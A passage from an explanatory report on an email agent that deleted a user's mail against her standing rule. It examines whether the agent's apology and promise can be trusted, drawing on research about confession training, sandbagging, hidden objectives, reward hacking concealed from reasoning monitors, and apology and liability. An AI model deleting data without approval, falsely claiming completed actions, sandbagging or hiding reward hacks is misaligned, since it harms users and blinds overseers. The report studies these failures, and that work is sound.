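The models were also unreliable about who could cancel a promise. Ordinarily, only the person who received it, or someone acting for them, can do that. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after a peer told them to, mostly without checking with anyone. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma still acted on the promise in 67% and 53% of runs after being properly released from it. Almost every model usually followed whoever spoke last. This would be worrying in an agent that reads email, where much of the incoming text comes from people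 other than its user, although the tests covered chat messages and not email.

### What has to happen for the new rule to work

The agent's claim about memory is the most useful part of its assurance, because it refers to something outside the conversation. For the rule to protect Yue's mail, the agent must really have written it to the file, OpenClaw must load it in the session where it matters, nothing may remove it in the meantime, the model must recognise that it applies, and the model must obey. The probability that the rule works is the product

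P(works) = P(written) × P(loaded) × P(intact) × P(applied) × P(obeyed)

where each term assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each were 95%, purely for illustration, the product would be 77%.

Tang and colleagues gave their four small open models a memory tool and asked them to remember things for later. In 10.4% of all responses in that set-up, the model said it had saved something without calling the tool. GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claim of a completed action in any of its 5,860 responses, so a strong model may do much better. Yue could open MEMORY.md to check whether her agent had saved what it said it had. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) advises users of Anthropic's coding agent to trust observed evidence over an agent's closing statement.

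OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md itself, so a rule there is more likely to be loaded than one in the daily notes, which the agent has to look up. But OpenClaw can also run scheduled tasks in isolated sessions, separate from the main chat. If Yue later had it tidy her mail that way, she would need to check that the file was loaded there too.

A rule in MEMORY.md has an advantage over one typed into the chat because OpenClaw supplies it again after each compaction. The promise itself is only a line in the conversation, so the next compaction could remove it, just as an earlier one may have removed Yue's instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users had given in 44 real coding sessions. About 81% survived the next summary, far more than in the artificial conversations that Wang and colleagues used. But instructions about how to work and what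 not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can work out what it is building from its half-finished work, but it can't recover an instruction like "don't act until I tell you to" that way.

An agent also doesn't notice when an early constraint drops out of its context. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an alternative to OpenClaw, points out that the agent will then contradict its own commitments "without any signal that something has gone wrong".

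The file can lose the rule in other ways. Shapira and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent can edit all of its workspace files, including its own operating instructions, so the agent that wrote the rule could shorten, reword or delete it while tidying up. Rafique and Bindschaedler cite a user report of a save that overwrote earlier notes instead of adding to them. They built a software layer that pins constraints in place and rejects destructive edits. In their tests, it eliminated the kinds of memory failure it was designed to prevent, as long as the essential text fitted into the available space. So software can reliably preserve the rule under that condition, but they tested only whether the right text was present, not whether a model would obey it.

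The model has to use judgement to apply the rule "Show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." It has to decide whether archiving one newsletter needs a plan, whether approval for Monday's batch covers Tuesday's, and whether "Keep going" counts as approval. A rule that allows an action under some condition gives the model more room for error than a flat ban.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agents whose memory systems could still return revoked instructions, agents took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. One scenario, the deletion of backups, accounted for 83 of the 116 failures. Its failure rate was 46.1%, and without it the overall rate was 4.6%. It was also the only scenario whose rule had an exception, for deletions with written approval from the chief information security officer. Yue's new rule has the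 same form, with her approval as the exception. But the backup scenario was also the only one in which the revoked text was worded as taking precedence over other rules, and the results can't show how much each feature contributed to the failures.

### How reliably do agents obey a written rule?

How often agents obey a rule varies too much between experiments for a single rate to describe it. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven families of models and found that agents reliably refused a forbidden action while the policy was in their context, then performed it once compaction had dropped the policy. If that held for Yue's agent, a rule that OpenClaw supplied on every turn would solve most of her problem. METR's instructions not to cheat, by contrast, were in the prompt and had almost no effect. The results may differ because a model trained to get high scores has a strong tendency to cheat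 when cheating raises the score, whereas a model asked to break a company policy may have little reason to do so.

Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy gives a fair idea of what a good memory file could do. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and adds any lasting rule to a separate list, which the program places after the summary at every compaction. The list kept 93% of the rules on average, far more than the summaries did, and 88% of those that restrict the agent's actions, as Yue's did. In tests where the model chose between an obedient and a disobedient response, it chose the obedient one 93% to 96% of the time.

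Results like these justify some confidence in a written rule, but they don't guarantee that the model will follow it. Soldani writes of the equivalent file in Claude Code that "an instruction in a project file is a preference", and he contrasts it with a permission rule, which the program enforces. The model weighs the text of MEMORY.md alongside the task and the mail. An approval gate works outside the model, so it doesn't depend on how the model weighs that text.

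### Five more sessions

A failure rate that sounds tolerable for one session can become large over several. In the inbox experiment, 13% of sessions still included a deletion after the user had restated the rule. If every session carries a probability p of a breach, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For five sessions at 13%, this is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%.

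| Chance of a breach per session | At least one in 5 sessions | At least one in 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (inbox experiment, rule not restated) | 83% | over 99% |
| 13% (inbox experiment, rule restated) | 50% | 94% |
| 4.6% (explicit prohibition, without backup deletion) | 21% | 61% |
| 1% (hypothetical) | 5% | 18% |

The 50% figure illustrates how risk accumulates and is not a forecast for Yue. It assumes that her agent would behave like gpt-oss-120b, that every session would involve a mailbox large enough to trigger compaction, that a user would keep urging the agent on, and that nothing outside the model would stop a deletion. It counts a session with one deleted email the same as a session with hundreds. It also assumes that a rule in a memory file and a rule the user has just repeated are equally effective. The rule in the memory file could work better, because OpenClaw supplies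 it on every turn, or worse, because it is further from the latest message.

The 13% is uncertain because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries. If the true rate were 8%, the five-session figure would be 34%, and at 20% it would be 67%.

Whether sessions are independent matters just as much. Suppose that 13% of users had an agent that broke the rule every time, perhaps because of a conflicting line in its instructions, and that everyone else's agent always kept it. The average rate per session would still be 13%, but a user's chance of at least one breach in five sessions would also be 13%. Real sessions probably fall between this case and full independence, since each one uses the same model, files and mailbox. Yue's agent may have had a lasting cause of this kind, because she suspected that she had missed an instruction telling it to be proactive. If so, the agent would have to weigh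 any new rule in the same files against that instruction in every session.

The same figures are also the best argument for the agent's remedy. Restating the rule more than halved the share of sessions with a deletion, which over five sessions would cut the expected number with a breach from 1.5 to 0.65. Writing a rule into a file that OpenClaw loads every time goes further than most apologies, and the user can read the rule there. If Yue found the line in MEMORY.md, she would have had good reason to think another purge less likely.

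But her reason would have been the rule in MEMORY.md. The agent could have written "it won't happen again" even if the edit to that file had failed or never happened. Yue could also have typed the same rule into the file herself before the agent saw her real inbox, and it would have had the same effect on how the agent handled that inbox.

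## Can models be trained to report their own misconduct reliably?

A model that apologises when reproached may never have been trained to make its apologies true. In ordinary training, the score for an answer combines many qualities, such as correctness, style and what users tend to prefer. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models specifically to report their own breaches and measured how often the reports are right.

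### OpenAI's confessions

Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known method in December 2025. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, a scoring program gives it a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The model answers a user's request in the ordinary way.
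2. A system message, which comes from the developer's side of the conversation, asks for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether it satisfied each one, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. During training, a separate model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

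A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard, then put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their actual length. In its confession, it marked the word-count instruction as "did not comply" and wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

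OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of breaches that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

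Barak and colleagues tested a somewhat improved version of the training, looking separately at cases with and without misbehaviour. When the model had done nothing wrong, it usually reported this correctly even before training, so there was little to improve. When it had misbehaved, training made it significantly more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure.

The results also varied between tests. One test measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. In most of the failures, the model admitted handing in wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases. The agents in the published incidents were likewise better at reporting what they had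 done than why.

### Why a model would confess

The obvious worry is that a model trained to earn rewards will learn to deceive whatever scores its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept that it could. Their argument is that honesty will usually pay better. Suppose a false denial gets past the judge with probability d, and the judge accepts an honest confession with probability h. Then confessing earns more on average whenever

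h > d

In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of cheating successfully, so cheating is the better policy for the main task. Once it has cheated, it can easily show how. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, the model does better by confessing, even though it could fool the same judge half the time with a denial.

OpenAI tested this by deliberately using a weak judge for both outputs. The task was again to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the instructions.

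This is good evidence that the inequality holds for breaches that are easy to point out, though it is less clear that it holds for others. Barak and colleagues compare telling the truth with making up an elaborate lie, but a model can also conceal a breach by leaving an instruction off its list, which takes no elaboration. The judge would have to notice that the instruction was missing.

Both OpenAI posts describe confessions as limited-scale research, and neither announces a product that includes them. In January 2026 Barak and colleagues hoped to add confession training to every environment OpenAI uses to train its production models. This would be practical because the judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model complied.

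### Models with something to hide

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, studied a harder case, in which a model has been told to keep a secret. Their training data consisted of 770 short conversations unrelated to secrets. These used 385 school-level questions, each answered once correctly and once falsely. In each conversation, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 to produce both the answers and the replies.

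They then gave the model long tasks, with instructions to pursue a hidden objective and keep it confidential. In one, it had to book travel for conference visitors and secretly choose only American Airlines, although this cost far more. In another, it had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

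They scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives the model admits to. Ordinary GPT-4.1 denied everything and scored 0. The trained version scored 0.98, and it falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the ordinary model revealed none.

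Honesty about school questions carried over to a very different situation, but for several reasons this is limited evidence about an agent's account of its own conduct.

The trained model admitted what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. It achieved its hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and its admissions did not distinguish those runs from the failures. A user who wanted to know whether her mail was gone would need to know whether the model had succeeded. The training also did not make the model behave better. It pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before and admitted them only when asked.

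The model could also read the secret in its context. Li and colleagues gave the trained model transcripts of work that ordinary GPT-4.1 had done and questioned it as if the work were its own. It detected hidden objectives only slightly less well than in its own work, though it recovered fewer details. Most of the detection therefore did not depend on special access to the internal states behind the original work.

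Training also made the model worse at following a developer's instruction when it conflicted with a user's. The trained version followed the developer's 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the original GPT-4.1. Confessing in these tests meant disobeying an order to keep quiet, so the trained model may have seemed more honest partly because it was less obedient. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was unlikely to be the main cause.

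They traced the side effect to training the model to give false answers. They could not drop that part, because a model trained only on the admissions revealed no details of its objectives. A 2026 follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li disputes this in its title, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* ("off policy" means that the mistakes in the training material are not the model's own). The follow-up also reports that the original method increases the model's factual errors on questions like those it was trained on. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids such side effects by training the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra numbers added to the model's own, which stays switched off while the model does its ordinary work.

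### Habits learned in training

An objective written in a prompt is easier to report than a habit that a model picked up in training, because the habit isn't written down where the model can read it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to report such habits. They made hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known habit, such as introducing new errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter that made each variant describe its habit, and attached it to models that hadn't been used to train it.

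The main test used 56 models that had hidden habits and had been trained by other researchers not to confess them. An investigating agent using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool. The improvement is modest, and the test was fairly generous because the agent had ten guesses per model.

Another model had learned 52 habits, all serving a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the program that scored it. It admitted to two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated the goal. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that a model with the adapter can report many of its habits without necessarily reporting their common cause.

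The adapter produced reports of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from two sandbagging models that ten earlier methods had failed to expose reliably, compared with 15.8% of responses from comparable models that were not sandbagging. By the arithmetic used earlier for admissions, one such report would raise the probability of sandbagging from 50% to 68%, which gives an auditor a useful lead but hardly proof.

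With the adapter, larger models reported their habits more accurately. For habits similar to those in the adapter's training, accuracy rose from 37.7% with a very small model to 77.3% with one of 14 billion parameters. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size tested, so size alone did not make the models report their habits accurately.

### What happens when training punishes an admission

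In October 2026 Google described an accident that shows why OpenAI keeps the two rewards apart. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task before answering. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They concern a small training run that was not part of any production model.

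During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 126 at the end, and about 46 would be silent, about four times as many as at the start.

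In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning from the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which may have come from the ordinary rewards for the task.

The lesson probably also applies to a model's reports to users, though these differ from its reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning a breach, the model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning it, and may keep committing it. Google's policy is not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who trains on users' ratings could impose the same penalty unintentionally if users gave low marks to answers that began with bad news. Rewarding every apology would also be a mistake, because the model could earn the reward by apologising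 for things it had not done. The confession score avoids both problems to the extent that the judge can tell whether a report is accurate.

Even then, the model may be honest only when it believes honesty is rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested models from the same line as OpenAI's o3 on a coding task that tempted them to break an explicit promise. The researchers first gave versions of each model different beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A version from late in training broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the models to falsify a log.

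A request for a confession is a clear sign to the model that honesty counts. That may well make confessions more reliable, so a low error rate in confessions may not carry over to what the same model tells a user in an ordinary chat.

### Breaches the model doesn't recognise

With all these methods, a model can confess only to what it recognises as a breach. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has bad goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. They conclude that auditors should also look for the goals directly.

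In one experiment, Li and colleagues chose difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to judge its answers by the real solutions, honesty about its answers mostly failed to carry over to hidden objectives. Most of that carryover returned when they instead trained it to judge its answers by its own mistaken beliefs. The training apparently teaches a model to say what it believes, so a model with a false belief about its conduct will sincerely give a false report.

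A lie detector wouldn't catch that, because there would be no lie to detect. Current detectors have trouble even with real lies. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use a model's internal activations or the probabilities of its answers. Their median accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to conceal something, where 0.5 is chance.

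OpenAI agrees that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues find this partly reassuring, because the more flagrant and deliberate the misbehaviour, the easier it should be for the model to give convincing evidence of it. Confessions should therefore work best where deception would be most worrying. They also suggest that a confessing model has an advantage over an outside reader because it can draw on the activations from its original work, though they had not yet tested whether this makes its confessions more accurate. They concede that a model may answer people's questions honestly but leave out misconduct that nobody thought to ask about.

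Their reply is stronger for a developer worried about a scheming model than for a user whose agent has caused damage, because the user loses the same emails whether the agent forgot a rule or defied it.

Sometimes, though, a model doesn't report a problem it is able to recognise. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave 100 logs of an agent's work to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, the agent had sent a query whose results never came back, and the user's last question depended on those results. Rocchia asked the model to answer the question and attach a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. Unlike the model OpenAI had trained for this kind of reporting, GPT-5.6 Sol had no special training for it.

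The record mentioned the missing results in 29 of the 100 logs, and in the other 71 it stated that nothing remained open. A second run gave 30 and 70. Whenever the answer beside it left out the gap, the record did too. Yet when Rocchia asked directly whether any query had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs he checked.

Rocchia tested a format he had designed himself, on one model and one kind of fault. He also reports results for the direct question only on logs that really were missing data, so the perfect score doesn't show how often the model would have wrongly said that data was missing from a complete log. Still, the model found the fault every time when the question named it, but missed most faults when given a routine request to report problems.

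### Where OpenClaw's reply stands

Yue's question named the fault too, and more specifically than Rocchia's did, because it restated the rule.

| Report | What prompts it | What training aimed at | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's confession | A standard request after an answer | A complete and accurate confession | Breach without a confession in 4.4% of test cases |
| Li and colleagues' self-report | A standard question about hidden objectives | Honest answers about its own mistakes | False admissions in 0–1% of cases without a hidden objective |
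| Shenoy and colleagues' adapter | General questions about unusual behaviour | Accurate descriptions of known habits | Sandbagging wrongly reported in 15.8% of responses from comparable models |
| Rocchia's record | A request sent with the task | No special training | "Nothing open" declared in 70–71% of logs with missing data |
| OpenClaw's reply to Yue | An accusation | Unknown, because the model is unknown | None published |

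A developer can request a confession after every answer, including the ones nobody has complained about. Those cases show how often the model reports a breach when there was none. With enough of them, a user could work out how much weight to give an admission, which Yue could not do from a single reply.

However, training for honest confessions might not have helped Yue much. A confession starts with a list of the instructions that applied. If compaction had removed "don't action until I tell you to" from the agent's context, the rule would probably have been missing from the list, and the agent could have reported in good faith that it had followed every instruction it had. The agent could have included the rule once Yue typed it again, but by then she already knew the agent had broken it.

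## What does an apology do to the person who receives it, and who answers for the harm?

OpenClaw's reply told Yue little that she didn't already know, but people seldom ask for an apology just to get information. An apology can calm the injured person, confirm that both sides accept the same rule, and persuade them to go on dealing with each other. It also identifies a wrongdoer. A false or empty apology can have these effects too, so they need to be examined separately from whether the agent's statements were true.

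### The parts of an apology

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by AI systems and lists twelve components of an apology, drawn from the literature on human apologies. OpenClaw's reply contains about half of them.

| Component | What it involves | OpenClaw's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | A word such as "sorry" | "I'm sorry" |
| Responsibility | Accepting blame | "I violated it" |
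| Affirmation | Showing awareness of the offence and its impact | Describes the trashing and archiving, but hardly mentions the impact |
| Explanation | Giving context for the behaviour | None |
| Moral admission | Recognising what was wrong about it | Says it was wrong because it broke Yue's rule |
| Regret | Wishing it had not happened | Nothing beyond "I'm sorry" |
| Reform | Resolving not to repeat it | A new rule in memory, and "it won't happen again" |
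| Repair | Offering to put things right | None |
| Petition | Asking for forgiveness | None |
| Dialogue | Listening and responding to the injured person | Answers Yue's question |
| Engagement | Showing concern for that person | Tells Yue she is right to be upset |
| Demonstration | Carrying out what was promised | Unknown |

Few real apologies contain all twelve. Harland and colleagues give the example of a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at a phone. "Sorry, that was careless, I'll replace it" would be enough, because the customer mainly wants a readable book and doesn't need to hear about the waiter's future behavior.

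OpenClaw's reply promised reform but offered no repair. Yue had more use for reform than the customer did, since she might use the agent again, but her deleted mail was also probably still recoverable from the trash. The agent could have offered to list what it had removed and restore it with her approval. An offer alone would have been worth little. Janelle Shane recounts on AI Weirdness that when she accused ChatGPT of eating her plums, it promised to bring more at 9 a.m., which it could not do. But if the agent had restored the mail, Yue could have checked her inbox herself.

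The philosopher Nick Smith sets a higher standard, which he calls the categorical apology. Some of its twelve features concern the apologiser rather than the wording. The apologiser must be responsible for the wrong, share the moral principle at stake, mean the apology, feel something like guilt or sorrow, and, for the rest of their life, resist temptations to reoffend. Smith treats the list as a benchmark, so an apology can fall short of it and still be genuine.

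### Can software apologise at all?

The philosophers P. D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can't apologise. In their view, apologising is an act, like giving a verdict as a judge, and it requires a suitable agent. An apology also expresses an attitude towards one's own conduct, whereas a chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of first-person language. Accepting an apology presupposes that whoever made it is accountable and can make credible commitments. A person who apologised after every complaint, justified or not, would be insincere, and a chatbot lacks even that person's wish to smooth things over.

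They also consider whether users could usefully pretend that a chatbot is apologising. A user can similarly treat a chatbot's statement that "the shop closes at six" as testimony, without believing that anyone is testifying, and then go to the shop to check. Pretending that the chatbot is sorry offers no such check and leads only to more pretence about the chatbot.

This argument works well against "I'm sorry" but less well against the rest of OpenClaw's reply, which included factual claims that Yue could check and use whether or not anyone was apologising. The argument also rests partly on the fact that many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next, and OpenClaw's memory files weaken that support. The philosophers add, though, that better behaviour after an apology wouldn't show a change of heart.

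Harland and colleagues are more hopeful because they look at what apologies achieve. An apology can comfort the recipient, show that the offender recognises the standard it broke, and give information about what happened and what to expect. That information is useful even if the offender feels nothing. They think an AI system can apologise properly only if it can attribute the fault to its own behaviour, explain the cause and change what it does in future. It must also detect the failure, unless the user reports it. In her question, Yue pointed out the failure and did most of the attributing for the agent.

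The two positions are closer than they look, because both papers make the usefulness of an apology depend on how well its words match the facts. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz accept that apologetic output could be informative if a system expressed more remorse for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong. The papers still differ on whether the system can take on blame, which matters most when somebody has to pay for the damage.

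### What apologies do to trust in robots

Most experiments on apologies by machines have used robots. Typically the robot makes a mistake and then apologises, denies responsibility, explains the mistake or promises to do better, and the researchers measure how far people's trust recovers.

In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people work alongside a robot that made three mistakes and responded with one of these strategies. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well after repeated mistakes, and denials worked worst. But no strategy fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after the third mistake, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's summary of the study, *Robot* (2023).

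The same researchers later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts to repair trust with no attempt. Apologies and explanations were the most effective strategies. Esterwood told Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, that the overall effect was statistically significant but "so small that it's not practically meaningful". An apology may matter more in some cases, but the average doesn't support the idea that a robot can win back trust with words.

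In an online study, *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) showed people a robot whose words and gestures repeatedly failed to match. When the robot promised to improve and then failed again, trust fell significantly more than when it had given a general apology. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar finding, in which a broken promise reduced trust more than no response. If people react to software agents in the same way, a user told "it won't happen again" could trust the agent less after a second purge than a user told nothing.

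In that situation, the extra loss of trust may be useful. A second failure shows that both the agent and its promise were unreliable, so it is sensible for a user to then take away its access to her mail. A developer who wants to keep customers may see the same reaction as a problem to solve with better wording.

Evidence seems to repair trust more than expressiveness does. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested apologies with facial and vocal expression on construction-style tasks. People became less willing to give the robot further work after only two errors. On tasks where the robot supplied information, the study links transparency to better trust repair, and it recommends that the robot show a photograph of the workspace or say how confident it is. The participants were students in a laboratory with none of their own property at stake.

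### What apologies do to trust in chatbots

Studies of language models are newer and measure different things. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, then asked them to choose between two apologies at a time. A rote apology contained only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added a cause, and an empathic one focused on the effect on the user.

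People preferred the explanatory apology overall and the rote one least, but the preference depended on the mistake. When the chatbot had steered a woman towards nursing or teaching, they favoured the empathic apology, and some saw the explanation, which blamed the training data, as an excuse. When it had invented a reference, no preference was statistically significant.

The popularity of explanations is awkward because models explain their own behaviour poorly. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and participants couldn't check them. About half of the comments from people who chose an explanatory apology praised the explanation, but a plausible but false one might have pleased them just as much. Every conversation also ended with the chatbot correcting its mistake and the user thanking it. The study measured which apology people liked, and it can't show whether they would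 have relied on the chatbot again.

In a study of 512 participants, *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) varied how an AI doctor responded to a failure in an online consultation. Participants reported that their trust recovered more when the system blamed itself, offered emotional support or seemed more human. OpenClaw's reply was well written by that standard, because it accepted the blame and told Yue that she was right to be upset. But accepting blame and offering sympathy don't give a patient, or the owner of an inbox, any reason to expect fewer errors.

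An investment game shows most clearly that wording can affect trust even when performance stays the same. Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, gave 132 students 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds and let them decide how many to invest on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. Trained staff secretly wrote Tobi's messages. Tobi spoke to some students as an equal, calling them "friend", and to others as a servant, calling them "master". The researchers arranged losses in the fourth and sixth rounds for everyone. Students whom Tobi called "friend" invested more coins, and their investments stayed relatively steady through the losses.

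The servant version responded to errors with humility and obedience, so that kind of response doesn't seem to protect trust. But the two versions differed throughout the game, and the study didn't isolate the effect of an apology.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 577 people that set an AI tool for drawing diagrams to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Errors on easy tasks didn't put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones, although failing at something easy might seem a clearer warning.

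Some users go further and learn from the failures. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 undergraduates over an academic year. It describes "repair literacy", a skill students acquire by working out what went wrong and then rephrasing, supplying context or starting again. A user with this skill might treat an apology as a cue to investigate.

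### Trust without reliability

Apologies can therefore raise trust without any gain in reliability, though with robots the effect is usually small. When researchers script a machine's errors in advance, as Mou and colleagues did, its wording may preserve trust but cannot make the machine more reliable.

Whether that harms the user depends on how accurate her trust was to begin with. Suppose that letting an agent sort an inbox saves work worth B, that an unapproved purge costs L, and that p is the chance of a purge. Using the agent is worthwhile only if

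p × L < B

With invented values of 1 for B and 10 for L, she gains on average only if the chance of a purge is below 10%. In the inbox experiment, 13% of sessions had a deletion after the user had restated the rule. If purges happened at that rate, she would lose an average of 0.3 per session, though most of the deletions in the experiment may have done less harm than a purge. If an apology led her to think the chance was 5%, she would expect to gain 0.5 and hand over her mail again. But reassurance would help someone who was so alarmed by one accident that she gave up a useful agent with a 1% failure rate.

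### Who answers for the harm?

The agent named itself as the wrongdoer when it wrote "I violated it". According to Harland and colleagues, an admission of responsibility is valid only if the offender caused the harm and understands and controls its actions. The agent's commands did remove the mail, but its understanding and control are much more doubtful. It also has no money to compensate anyone.

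Users seem to know this. In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, participants rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their actions at an average of 2.53 on a seven-point scale. When they explained their ratings, 39% wrote that chatbots are only programs, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use them.

In Yue's case those people are Yue herself, the developers of OpenClaw and the company that made the model. Kate Crawford warned at Mobile World Congress about what happens when nobody in such a chain accepts responsibility. She called it "accountability laundering", and Ahmed quotes her defining it by the excuse companies give: "I mean, the algorithm did it." She wanted an audit of the whole "agent train" to establish what went wrong and who was responsible.

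An agent that readily confesses makes this excuse easier, because the company can point to its product's admission. There is no sign that anyone used OpenClaw's reply this way. Yue publicly took the blame, and OpenClaw was a free, open-source project, not a service a company ran for her. Crawford's argument is stronger when a company both sells an agent and controls the records of what the agent did.

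The AI Incident Database lists Peter Steinberger and other agent developers as the alleged developers. It lists Yue both as the alleged deployer, meaning the person who put the system to use, and as one of those harmed. It names OpenClaw as the system involved, not as a responsible party, and doesn't list any model company. The OECD's incident database classes the case as harm to property, attributes it to a malfunction, and doesn't identify anyone as responsible.

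Yue candidly accepted blame, but that doesn't settle how much of the blame was hers. She trusted an unfinished tool with her real mail, but only after weeks of testing, and its website advertised that it clears inboxes. The developers built a program in which compaction could remove a user's rule and still leave the agent able to delete mail. The model company's share depends on whether the model broke a rule it still had or lost the rule in a summary, and only the session log could show which happened. If the rule was lost in the summary, the fault lies partly with the model that wrote the summary and partly with a design that relied on it.

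In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered the idea that a chatbot might be responsible for what it said. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after the death of a grandmother. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy, on another page of its website, excluded claims after travel.

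Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

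Before the case, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The admission and the prospect of a fix came from a human being, but Moffatt still needed an order against the company to get a refund.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. It arose from a small claim about false information, and Air Canada gave no reasons for its argument about liability. The airline also ran the chatbot for its customers, whereas Yue ran OpenClaw on her own computer for herself. If her agent had trashed a client's mail, similar reasoning would hold Yue responsible first, because she had put the agent to work. It wouldn't settle whether she could recover anything from OpenClaw's developers or the model's maker.

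## What would count as evidence and assurance instead?

The table lists what could test each of the five claims in the agent's reply to Yue and what would remain unknown afterwards.

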